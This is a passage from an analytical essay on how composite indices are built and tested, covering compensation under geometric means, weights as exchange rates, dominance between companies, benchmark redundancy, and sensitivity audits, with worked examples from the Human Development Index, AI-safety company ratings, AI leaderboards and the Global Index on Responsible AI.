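Zimbabwe had an income of \$176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, so the formula values an extra year of life there at about 50 cents. In Qatar, with an income of about \$79,000 and a life expectancy of 76, it values a year at nearly \$9,000. An arithmetic mean with the same goalposts would have given about \$18 for Zimbabwe and \$8,200 for Qatar. The reform was meant to stop income from making up for short lives, but it made this far easier in the poorest country. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still improve its score with a little economic growth.

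The cause is the same as with FLI's zeros. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and Zimbabwe's income was so close to the lower goalpost that its income component was only about 0.01, so one more dollar per person raised it by 7%. With a lower goalpost of \$100, which the UNDP adopted the following year, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about \$3.70. Ravallion argued that a different formula could limit compensation without these side effects, and he didn't want to return to perfect substitution.

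Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, replied in *The HDI 2010* (2011) that it measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and is not a welfare function for governments to maximise. They argued that the ratios are therefore not prices of human life. A little money greatly expands what very poor people can do, so on this view it is reasonable for the index to place a high value on income in poor countries.

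The reply addresses only part of the objection, the most shocking reading of the 50 cents. Anyone who uses the index to say that one country has overtaken another accepts, for that comparison, the rates at which it trades one component for another, whether or not they think of those rates as prices. AI indices make similar trades. In FLI's total, for example, gaining a full letter grade on information sharing makes up for losing one on existential safety. Index makers should publish a few such examples, because readers can judge them more easily than a formula.

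### Seventeen methods on ten fictitious countries

da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested how much the choice of method changes a ranking. They invented ten countries with data on carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income, and ranked them by 17 methods. They deliberately made two countries extreme: country C was worst on both environmental indicators, and country I on all three social ones.

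Thirteen of the other 16 methods produced rankings close to that of the arithmetic mean, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 (1 would be an identical order):

| Method | Rank correlation with the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.97 |
| Majority comparisons (Copeland) | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean with unequal weights | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.88 |
| PROMETHEE, an outranking method | 0.75 |
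| Data envelopment analysis | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.55 |

The last two methods, which derive their weights from the data, disagreed most with the rest. Principal component analysis put country C first because it gave the environmental indicators negative weights. PROMETHEE's low figure is also partly due to its weights, since its correlation with an arithmetic mean that used the same weights was 0.90. In this exercise, the choice of weights mattered as much as the choice of formula.

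The researchers also found that a method's label is a poor guide to its behaviour. Majority comparisons are non-compensatory in the strict sense, yet they ranked country C sixth, while the arithmetic mean ranked it eighth. C did well against many countries on the three social indicators, and the method ignored how bad its environmental results were, as with xAI and Z.ai.

To measure directly how far high scores make up for low ones, the researchers compared a balanced country that scored 0.4 on every indicator with a lopsided one that scored 1 on both environmental indicators and 0 on the rest. An arithmetic mean gives the two countries the same score, while a geometric mean or a minimum gives the lopsided one 0. Under a method that subtracts a penalty for imbalance, the lopsided country kept 62% of the balanced country's score when the scale started at 0, but 90% on the method's original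 scale, which starts at 70. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so they mean little unless it has a real zero.

The correlations are only illustrative, because they come from ten invented countries and five indicators. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn against interpreting differences below about 0.1, and most of the differences among the 13 similar methods are smaller than that. They didn't test other ways of normalising the data or allow for errors in it. They expect the formula to matter less when components rise and fall together, as FLI's domain grades do.

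Scores can also differ greatly when the rank correlation is high. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the minimum moved Country C only from eighth place to joint ninth, but cut its score from 0.47 to 0. The lower score hardly matters to someone reading a league table, but it would determine whether C met a minimum standard.

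## Weights and the influence each component really has

Index makers usually present weights as showing how important each component is. In a weighted sum, the weights also set the exact rate at which a company can trade one component for another.

### Weights as exchange rates

The invented index gives safety tests a weight of 0.5, incident reporting 0.3 and whistleblowing policy 0.2. One more test out of 20 adds 0.5/20 = 0.025 to a company's total. Reporting incidents one day sooner, on a 30-day scale, adds 0.3/30 = 0.010. Moving up one step on the 1–5 whistleblowing scale adds 0.2/4 = 0.050. A company can therefore offset dropping one test by reporting incidents two and a half days sooner, or offset dropping two tests by improving its whistleblowing rating by one step. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings* that, in general, the ratio $w_i/w_j$ is the amount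 by which component $j$ must rise to offset a fall of one unit in component $i$.

Equal weights also imply trade-offs between components. If each component has a weight of one third, one step on the whistleblowing rating counts as much as five safety tests or reporting seven and a half days faster. Someone who chose equal weights to stay neutral might not want to defend those trade-offs.

The rates at which components trade off against each other depend on the components' scales as well as their weights, as with min-max normalisation. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether incident reporting "deserves" 30% without saying what improvement earns full marks.

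### Weights hidden in the number of indicators

An index without explicit weights is still weighted by its structure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point per indicator, so the weights of its three domains (34%, 30% and 36%) are their shares of the indicators. Splitting one disclosure into two indicators would double its weight.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) weights its six domains equally, so a domain with more indicators does not count for more. But the domains contain between 4 and 10 indicators, so the number of indicators can still affect how much each topic counts. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would carry 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so that topic would carry 12.5%, almost seven times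 as much as military use of AI, which is one of nine indicators of current harms. Reviewers can correct for this because they choose their own weights within a domain.

Weighting all 37 indicators equally would make the domains' weights unequal instead. Information sharing would rise from 17% of the total to 27%, while existential safety would fall to 11%. Applying these weights to the published letter grades leaves the order of the nine companies unchanged but shrinks OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.15 to 0.10.

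SaferAI publishes its weights at every level, so readers can calculate each criterion's weight in the total score. Stelling and colleagues give the identification of unknown risks 20% of the risk identification dimension, which is itself a quarter of the total, so this criterion has a weight of 5%. But no company scores above 10% on it, so every company loses between 4.5 and 5 points, and the criterion can change the difference between two companies' total scores by at most half a point.

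### How index makers choose weights

The main attraction of equal weighting is that everybody can understand it, but it does not optimise anything. It is a reasonable default when an index's makers have no evidence or agreement on anything better. It works badly when several components measure the same thing, because that thing then counts several times.

Some makers ask experts to set the weights instead. In the budget method, each expert divides 100 tokens among the components, and the average allocation becomes the weights. These weights summarise the panel's opinion, so they depend on who is on the panel. Experts also tend to judge importance in the abstract and may not consider the scales. An expert may regard incident reporting as vital and still think that a delay of one day rather than two hardly matters. The makers can reduce this problem by describing the worst and best values on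 each scale and asking how much the change from worst to best matters.

Experts may find it easier to compare two components at a time. Suppose an expert says that safety tests are twice as important as incident reporting, and incident reporting three times as important as whistleblowing policy. Tests should then be six times as important as whistleblowing policy, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert says that tests are only four times as important as whistleblowing policy, no weights fit all three answers. The analyst can then use the weights whose ratios come closest on a logarithmic scale, about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. Comparing pairs reveals contradictions that dividing a budget of points would hide, but consistent answers can still be poor ones. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 15 for six domains to 666 for 37 indicators.

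Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data instead of from experts. The analyst finds the weighted sum with the largest variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. This separates the cases along whatever direction they differ most. If two of three standardised components correlate at 0.7 and the third correlates with neither, the first principal component gives the third a weight of zero, however much it matters. Paruolo and colleagues point out that such weights don't reflect the values behind an index and are hard to explain. They cite the Product Market Regulation Index, whose makers replaced the method with a simpler and more transparent one.

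"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each company the weights that suit it best. For company $c$, the analyst solves

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_q w_q I_{q,c}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_q w_q I_{q,k}\le 1\ \text{ for every company } k$$

A company scores 1 if there is at least one set of weights under which no other company beats it. A score of 0.7 means it is 30% behind the leader even under the weights that suit it best, so the choice of weights can't explain the gap. The method suits countries or companies with legitimately different priorities, but it makes weaknesses easy to hide. Applied to SaferAI's four dimensions, it gives xAI and Google DeepMind the same score of 0.75. Both do best with all the weight on risk analysis, where each has 21% and OpenAI leads with 28%. Risk treatment, where xAI has 5% and Google DeepMind has 27%, then has no effect on their scores. On FLI's letter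 grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all score 1 because they share the highest grade for risk assessment. Setting a minimum weight for every component limits such results, but someone has to choose the minimums.

(Analysts can also weight sources by how precisely each one measures a hidden trait, which requires a statistical model of the errors.)

### Stated weight and actual influence

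Whichever method the makers use, the published weights may say little about which components decide who scores high. Paruolo and colleagues measure this with a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio. For a total $y$ and a component $x_i$,

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[\,y\mid x_i\,]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The numerator of $S_i$ is the variance of the average total at each value of the component. $S_i$ is the share of the variance in totals that would disappear, on average, if every case had the same value on component $i$. When the relationship is linear, $S_i$ is the squared correlation between component and total. Paruolo and colleagues also fit smooth curves because many of the relationships they found were not linear.

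Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose first that the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Then suppose that all three have a variance of 1, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7:

| Influence on the total ($S_i$) | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
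|---|---|---|---|
| Publications vary more | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Teaching and administration correlate | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the second case the sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Its covariance with publications is 1 and with teaching 1.7, which gives 1²/4.4 = 0.23 and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.66. (For the first case the preprint prints 0.016 for teaching and administration. That must be a slip, because the influences of uncorrelated components add up to 1.)

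Standardising the components would fix the first problem but not the second. Min-max scores usually have both problems, because they all range from 0 to 1 but their variances differ.

Real indices show gaps of the same kind. These are some of the results for the 2009 Human Development Index, the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, and the Sustainable Society Index, which compares countries:

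| Index | Component | Stated weight | Influence ($S_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | School and university enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| University ranking | Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.38 |
| | Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 0.21 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 0.64 |
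| | Sustainable world | 29% | 0.06 |

In the Human Development Index, life expectancy had three times the weight of enrolment but the same influence, because the components correlate so strongly that each one ranks countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some of the five parts correlate negatively. A country that scores high on one tends to score low on another, and the part called "sustainable world" has almost no influence on the result.

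Makers who dislike such a result might try to choose weights that give each component the influence they want. Paruolo and colleagues worked out when this is possible. It was possible for the Sustainable Society Index if the weight of "sustainable world" rose from 29% to 41% and that of "sustainable use of resources" fell to 16%. The other four additive indices they examined would each have needed at least one negative weight, and an index that lowers a country's score for better schooling is hard to defend. In those cases the makers have to change the components or admit that they can't achieve the stated balance.

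A component can have a high $S_i$ even if it contributes nothing to the index. FLI's letter grades for existential safety have a squared correlation of 0.90 with the average of all six domains. If FLI gave that domain no weight, the figure would still be 0.87, because companies with better grades in existential safety also have better grades in the other domains.

The effective weight, a later measure from psychometrics, handles this case better. It is the covariance between the weighted component and the total, divided by the variance of the total, so a component with no weight gets zero. Existential safety has a stated weight of 17% but an effective weight of 11%, because its grades run only from F to D+. Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative and so aren't proper shares of the variance. This objection is sound for the Sustainable Society Index but doesn't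 apply to FLI or SaferAI, where all the effective weights are positive.

Both measures, calculated from the published scores of SaferAI's twelve companies, give a mixed picture:

| Dimension | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Squared correlation with total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 8.0 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Risk analysis | 25% | 6.9 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 11.2 | 0.79 | 31% |
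| Risk governance | 25% | 12.0 | 0.70 | 31% |

Companies differ most on treatment and governance, so these two dimensions account for more than 60% of the variation in the totals. The imbalance is moderate compared with Paruolo and colleagues' examples. The least influential dimension has 76% as much influence as the most influential one, compared with about 6% in the Sustainable Society Index.

None of this changes the exchange rates. In the dean's second case, an extra point for publications still adds exactly as much as an extra point for teaching, so a lecturer who complains that research has become dispensable is mistaken. The stated weight is the right figure for a company deciding what to improve, but a reader who wants to know why one company outranks another also needs each component's actual influence.

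### Dominance

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights at all. If company A scores at least as high as company B on every component, A's total is at least as high under any weights that aren't negative. This follows from writing the gap as

$$CI_A-CI_B=\sum_q w_q\,(I_{q,A}-I_{q,B})$$

where every term is zero or more. The converse also holds: if B is ahead on even one component, putting all the weight there puts B ahead overall. When A is at least equal everywhere and ahead somewhere, A dominates B. Dominance also survives a switch to a geometric mean or a minimum, apart from possible ties, because a higher component never lowers either of them.

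On the letters that the Future of Life Institute publishes, Anthropic equals or beats every other company in every domain, so no weighting can put another company above it. OpenAI likewise dominates everyone except Anthropic, and Google DeepMind dominates the remaining six. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, dominance settles 31. The other five can change places if one domain gets enough weight and the other five domains share the rest equally:

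| Company ahead with equal weights | Company behind | Domain that gets more weight | Weight at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Current harms | 39% |
| Meta | Z.ai | Current harms | 44% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Risk assessment | 38% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Risk assessment | 29% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Current harms | 36% |

A reader who cares mainly about the harm models do now could reasonably give the current harms domain a weight of 40% or more. Meta would then lose fourth place to Alibaba Cloud, because Meta has a D- in that domain and Alibaba Cloud has a C-.

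The letter grades hide some differences, however. If FLI rounds domain grades down, the published totals put the point at which Alibaba Cloud passes Meta somewhere between 38% and 49%. Anthropic also doesn't lead every domain. FLI states that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, although both have a C+. If both grades were rounded down to C+, OpenAI's lead there must be less than 0.4. Because Anthropic leads by 0.38 in the total, risk assessment would need at least 57% of the weight to put OpenAI first if the other domains shared the rest equally. Less could be enough if the rest went mostly to existential safety, where both companies have a D+. Anthropic's first place is still very secure, but calculating the exact margin would require the numerical domain scores.

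SaferAI's first place is far less secure. Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 34% to 33%, and neither dominates the other:

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34.3% | 32.1% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

Raising the first two weights from 0.25 to 0.3 and lowering the others to 0.2 reverses the order. Moving just five percentage points of weight from governance to risk analysis produces a virtual tie. Few people could say with confidence that governance deserves 25% rather than 20%, so the table supports calling Anthropic and OpenAI joint leaders. One or the other dominates each of the remaining ten companies, so no set of weights can put any of those ten first.

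Checking for dominance takes a few minutes and requires no agreement about weights. Index makers could report which pairs this check can rank and, for close pairs near the top, how much the weights would have to change to reverse their order.

### Overlapping benchmarks

AI leaderboards often give several benchmarks equal weight in an average, on the assumption that each adds something new. Sha and Zhao (2026) tested this assumption in *BenchScope* on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face launched in 2024. The leaderboard ranks 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning.

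They estimate how many independent directions the scores contain. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of variation along the $i$-th principal component, the effective dimensionality is

$$ED=\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The leaderboard's six benchmarks behave like roughly two unrelated ones. Their effective number is 1.7, on a scale where six unrelated benchmarks with equal variance would have a value of 6 and six copies of one benchmark a value of 1. A single principal component accounts for 76% of the variation in scores. BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) have a rank correlation of 0.96, so an equally weighted average comes close to counting one ability twice.

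Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible combination equally likely. The leading model changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. Drawing weights this way gives the heaviest benchmark about 41% of the total on average. When they kept the weights closer to equal, typically between about 12% and 21%, the leader changed in 12% of draws. This second test is fairer to an index maker who believes the benchmarks are about equally important, but it still shows that first place can change with the weights.

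They attribute this fragility to the redundancy, but redundancy alone can't explain it. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, changing the weights would have no effect. Weights matter where benchmarks disagree, and on this leaderboard they disagree more about the strongest models (effective dimensionality 2.5) than about the tier just below (about 1.4). The overall leader, for example, ranks only 441st in mathematics. Redundancy instead tilts an equally weighted average towards the ability that the overlapping benchmarks share.

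Removing a benchmark amounts to giving it a weight of zero. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, which adds almost no independent information, the top model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Yet nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, and Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was 0.95. The leaderboard therefore identifies strong models fairly well but is unreliable for choosing the best one.

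Index makers can counter double counting by giving similar benchmarks less weight. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) use a language model to turn each benchmark's description into a vector, then divide each benchmark's weight by its number of close neighbours, counting nearer ones more, so that two identical entries share one weight. They tested the method by listing some benchmarks several times in a set of developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 places under the adjusted weights.

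The adjustment can give an ability too little weight when scores are missing. If two near-identical benchmarks each get half a weight and a model's developer reported only one of them, the ability they measure counts too little in that model's score. Lin and Lin therefore recommend calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks its developer reported. This removed the problem in their controlled tests, but it means that different models have different weights.

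The adjusted weights didn't noticeably improve the ranking's predictions of results on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The rank correlation with those results differed by about 0.002 between adjusted and equal weights. So the method mainly protects against accidental or deliberate padding. It uses benchmark descriptions to identify overlap, but two benchmarks with similar descriptions may still provide separate evidence about the same ability. Removing all overlap would discard the extra reliability that repeated measurement brings.

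### A ranking that weights barely change

Reweighting has much less effect in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), in which seven AI models ran a simulated online clothing shop. The total score is 70% business results, 20% reliability in shipping orders and handling returns, and 10% continuity, the share of simulated time during which the model attended to the shop.

| | Business | Reliability | Total (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Total (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
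|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

Every model scored 1.000 for continuity, so that component adds 0.1 to each total and doesn't affect the order. Raghuvanshi and colleagues compared their weights with two alternatives, the reliability-heavy set in the last column and business results alone. The only change was that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place. They conclude that the ranking is stable. The component scores support a stronger conclusion, because in 20 of the 21 pairs of models, one model scores at least as high as the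 other on every component, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. In the remaining pair, GPT-5.6 Sol passes Gemini 3.8 Flash when the weight on business results is less than about 1.9 times the weight on reliability.

The models' comparison with people is more sensitive to the weights. Human experts who ran the same shop scored 0.599 for business and 0.944 for reliability, for an overall score of 0.708, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lead on business alone, or if business had more than about six times the weight of reliability. The choice of attempts matters even more. The human score includes a few retries and replacements, some after coaching, and counting only the earliest completed attempts lowers it to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

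## Testing how far a ranking depends on its designers' choices

Trying one or two other sets of weights, as StoreBench did, tests only the choice of weights. Index makers also decide which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalise and which formula to use, and a change that has no effect alone may matter in combination with another. Uncertainty analysis varies all these choices together and records how far the ranks move. Sensitivity analysis then shows which choices moved them.

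### Recomputing an index thousands of times

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed using both methods while an index is still being built. The OECD handbook, which all three also worked on, demonstrates the procedure on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by eight indicators such as patents and internet use.

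The analyst starts by listing the defensible options for each choice and giving every option a probability. The handbook's first demonstration has these:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Min-max, z-scores or raw values |
| Indicators | Keep all eight, or drop any one |
| Formula | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean or an outranking method |
| Weighting method | Token budgets, pairwise comparisons or benefit of the doubt |
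| Expert who sets the weights | Any one of 20 |

A computer then picks an option from each row at random, recomputes the index and stores every country's rank. (Some combinations don't fit together; benefit of the doubt, for instance, needs no expert.) After thousands of rounds, each country has a distribution of ranks, and the analyst reports its median and its 5th and 95th percentiles. The analyst can also summarize the whole list by averaging how many places the countries moved from their published ranks. For the 23 countries in this demonstration, the average was almost three places, and in some rounds it reached nine.

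These intervals measure disagreement among designs, although they look like ordinary confidence intervals. Their width depends on which options are listed, as the handbook's own results show. With three formulas included, the handbook concluded that the index would not be a robust measure if experts really disagreed that much. When it instead assumed that everyone had agreed on an arithmetic mean, the ranking became much more stable. An index maker who lists only designs similar to the published one will therefore get narrow intervals almost automatically.

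### First-order and total sensitivity

Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as one country's rank, let $X_i$ be one design choice, and let $X_{\sim i}$ be all the other choices. The two standard measures are

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the designers fixed choice $i$ and left the others open. It has the same form as Pearson's correlation ratio, with a design choice in place of a component. The total index $S_{Ti}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if they fixed every choice except $i$, so it includes the effects of interactions between choice $i$ and the others.

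Suppose a company's rank depends on two formulas and two sets of weights, with all four combinations equally likely. It ranks eighth when the geometric mean is used with the second set of weights, and fourth in the other three cases. The variance of its rank is 3. Its average rank is 4 under one formula and 6 under the other, which is a variance of 1, so the formula's first-order index is 0.33. With the weights fixed, changing the formula makes no difference under the first set (variance 0) and a difference of four places under the second (variance 4). These variances average 2, so the formula's total index is 0.67. The weights have the same first-order and total indices as the formula. The two first-order indices add up to only 0.67 because the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the formula and the weights.

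For the Technology Achievement Index, the handbook gives these figures for the average shift in rank:

| Design choice | First-order | Total | First-order, arithmetic mean only | Total, arithmetic mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.25 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Indicator dropped | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Weighting method | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
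| Normalisation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Filling of missing data | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the first analysis, the choice of expert has a very low first-order index but a total index of 0.40, so it matters mainly through its interactions with other choices. The first-order index is useful for deciding which dispute to settle first, while a total index near zero identifies choices that need no debate, such as normalisation here. Interactions can also have a large effect on a single country's rank. The Netherlands typically ranks anywhere from about 6th to 16th, depending on the combination of formula and weighting method.

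### Audits by the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), which co-wrote the handbook, also audits other organisations' indices at their request. The JRC (2020) describes these audits as statistical assessments of composite indicators for European institutions and international organisations. By 2015 it had assessed more than 100 indices and scoreboards.

The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) checked the data for gaps and outliers, and tested whether each indicator correlates with the group it belongs to. They also simulated alternative ways of filling gaps, weighting and aggregating. The JRC (2025) reports that every published rank lay within its simulated 90% interval. That is a weak result by itself, and the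 width of the intervals is more informative, since a rank of 40th would also lie within an interval from 10th to 70th.

The auditors describe statistical soundness as "necessary but not sufficient". They don't certify that the makers have defined innovation well, or that high-ranking countries will go on to innovate more. One indicator, the "youth demographic dividend", gives higher scores to countries with young populations, yet it correlates at −0.76 with the index as a whole. The auditors warn that this negative correlation makes it harder to separate countries and leaves ranks more sensitive to weights. They still advise the makers to consider keeping the indicator, because it may capture future potential, especially in Africa. The makers, not the auditors, have to decide whether a young population belongs in the definition of innovation.

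In these audits, the JRC is also partly checking its own advice. It helped the Global Innovation Index's developers settle the weighting scheme in 2012, and they acted on some of its audit suggestions before computing the final ranks. This advice probably improved the index.

Following statistical advice can even make an index a worse measure of its construct. Saisana, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *COIN Tool*, a guide to the JRC's spreadsheet for such checks, suggest a weight of zero for indicators whose correlations are negative or close to zero. In a formative index, that could remove content the other indicators lack. The guide does warn, however, that a very robust one-dimensional index is not necessarily better than a very volatile multidimensional one.

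### The pre-audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

The makers of the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) publish a "pre-audit" of its 2026 edition, done with an adapted version of the JRC's tool. Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent but don't name the auditor. One of their co-authors, Daniela Benavente, also co-wrote the tool's user guide.

The pre-audit combined seven ways of normalising, three sets of weights, and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean of the three pillars, which makes 42 versions. Four rankings built from countries' ranks on the indicators and one built from majority comparisons bring the total to 47. A 48th version, without estimates for missing data, served only for comparison. (The appendix gives the total as 46, but its list adds up to 48.) The pre-audit used this fixed grid rather than thousands of random draws, and Adeleke and colleagues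 ranked the choices by influence without reporting sensitivity indices.

GIRAI's published weights are 0.6 for government policy, 0.1 for civil society engagement and 0.3 for enabling conditions. They come from the first edition, for which the core team divided 100 points among the pillars. Civil society engagement has a low weight partly because its influence on policy is indirect, and partly because the data on it vary more in availability and comparability. Equal weights would more than triple its share. The third set of weights was random within a fixed range, which kept it closer to the published weights than equal weights are.

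Because many countries score zero on survey indicators, the analysts added 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric mean, then subtracted 50 from the result. For a country with 60 for policy, 0 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions, the published weights give an arithmetic mean of 48. An ordinary geometric mean would be 0, but the adjusted one is 45.7, so the adjusted version penalises low scores much less. Even so, geometric means produced the largest departures from the published ranking, especially when combined with equal weights. Changing the normalisation under an arithmetic mean had the least effect.

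The published intervals leave those departures out. They cover only the 15 versions with a linear normalisation and an arithmetic mean, and the analysts also dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, which leaves 13. Some of the results are:

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| Estonia | 10 | 5–20 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
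| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

The interval spans five places or fewer for 33% of the 135 countries, and ten or fewer for 65%. Intervals wider than ten places are most common in the middle third of the ranking, where 23 of the 45 countries have them, compared with 13 in the top third and 10 in the bottom third.

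Adeleke and colleagues argue that the restriction fits the index's own method and is easier to interpret. This is reasonable for readers who accept that strong policies can make up for a weak civil society. For readers who reject that premise, the intervals are too narrow because they leave out the other versions. Even within the restricted intervals, South Africa's published rank is close to the worst and China's is close to the best, so another design would be far more likely to raise South Africa and lower China than the reverse. The small weight on civil society is a plausible reason, since switching to equal weights is the largest change among these versions.

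Estimates for missing data affected the ranks of a few countries. Without those estimates, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four.

The analysts also removed one indicator at a time. The share of a country's energy from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, with a combined shift of 34 places, followed by cultural and linguistic diversity with 30 and access to redress with 24. If 34 is the total for all 135 countries, the average country moved by only a quarter of a place, which seems too little for an indicator that carries 2% or 3% of the weight and correlates weakly (0.14) with the neighbouring indicator, rule of law. The figure may instead combine the largest rise and the largest fall. Either way, it is odd that the energy indicator has the largest effect, because a country with good rivers for hydropower gains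 points on it whatever its government does about AI.

The grid omits two sources of uncertainty. One is the penalty of 4% to 10% on a country's score if its government deploys AI systems with unacceptable risks. The other is error by the researchers who coded the policies. Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the pre-audit confirms the index as "reliable", but the pre-audit can't show reliability in the usual sense because nobody scored the same evidence twice for it.

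### High correlations in the Sentience Readiness Index

Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scored 31 jurisdictions on how well prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. Language models proposed scores from 0 to 100 in six categories, and reviewers then revised them. The United Kingdom came first with 49. Rost sorts the totals into tiers of 20 points and reports four tests of the design:

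| Change | Rank correlation with the published order | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest weights moved by 5 points | Above 0.99 | At most two jurisdictions change tier |
| Equal weights | 0.995 | One changes tier |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 | Italy falls from 24th to 29th |
| 30% each for research and adaptive capacity, 10% for each other category | 0.957 | Ten change tier |

The first two tests are narrow. The published weights are 20% for two categories and 15% for the other four, so switching to equal weights changes no category's weight by more than 3.4 percentage points. None of the four tests comes close to representing the view that professional readiness matters more than all the other categories combined.

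The correlations also sound more reassuring than they should. With $n$ cases, and $d$ as the number of places each one moves, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The United Kingdom stayed first in every test, but if it had fallen to tenth and the nine jurisdictions below it had each moved up one place, $\sum d^2$ would have been 81 + 9 = 90 and $\rho$ would have been 0.982, the same figure that Rost reports for the geometric mean. In a longer list, an even larger fall can leave the correlation higher. The leader in a ranking of 135 countries could drop to 50th in the same way, and the correlation would still be 0.994. Readers who care about particular places in the ranking can learn more from the largest individual moves and from changes near the top or near a cut-off.

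In the fourth test, for example, applying the test's weights to the published category scores lifts the Netherlands from 19th to 8th, because it scores 65 for research and 70 for adaptive capacity but only 8 for institutional engagement. The correlation of 0.957 does not reveal this 11-place jump.

Rescoring jurisdictions changed their totals more than most of the design changes did. For the 15 jurisdictions scored at least three times, the standard deviation between rounds averaged 4.4 points, while only 6.9 points separate 9th place from 19th. The Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, and its highest score would have put it above the United Kingdom's published 49. Some of this movement may be reviewers correcting mistakes. Rost acknowledges the volatility and recommends relying on tiers instead of exact ranks, but a jurisdiction's tier can also change between rounds. The United States,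 which Rost lists among the most stable cases, ranged from 38.5 to 50.3, which crosses the tier boundary at 40.

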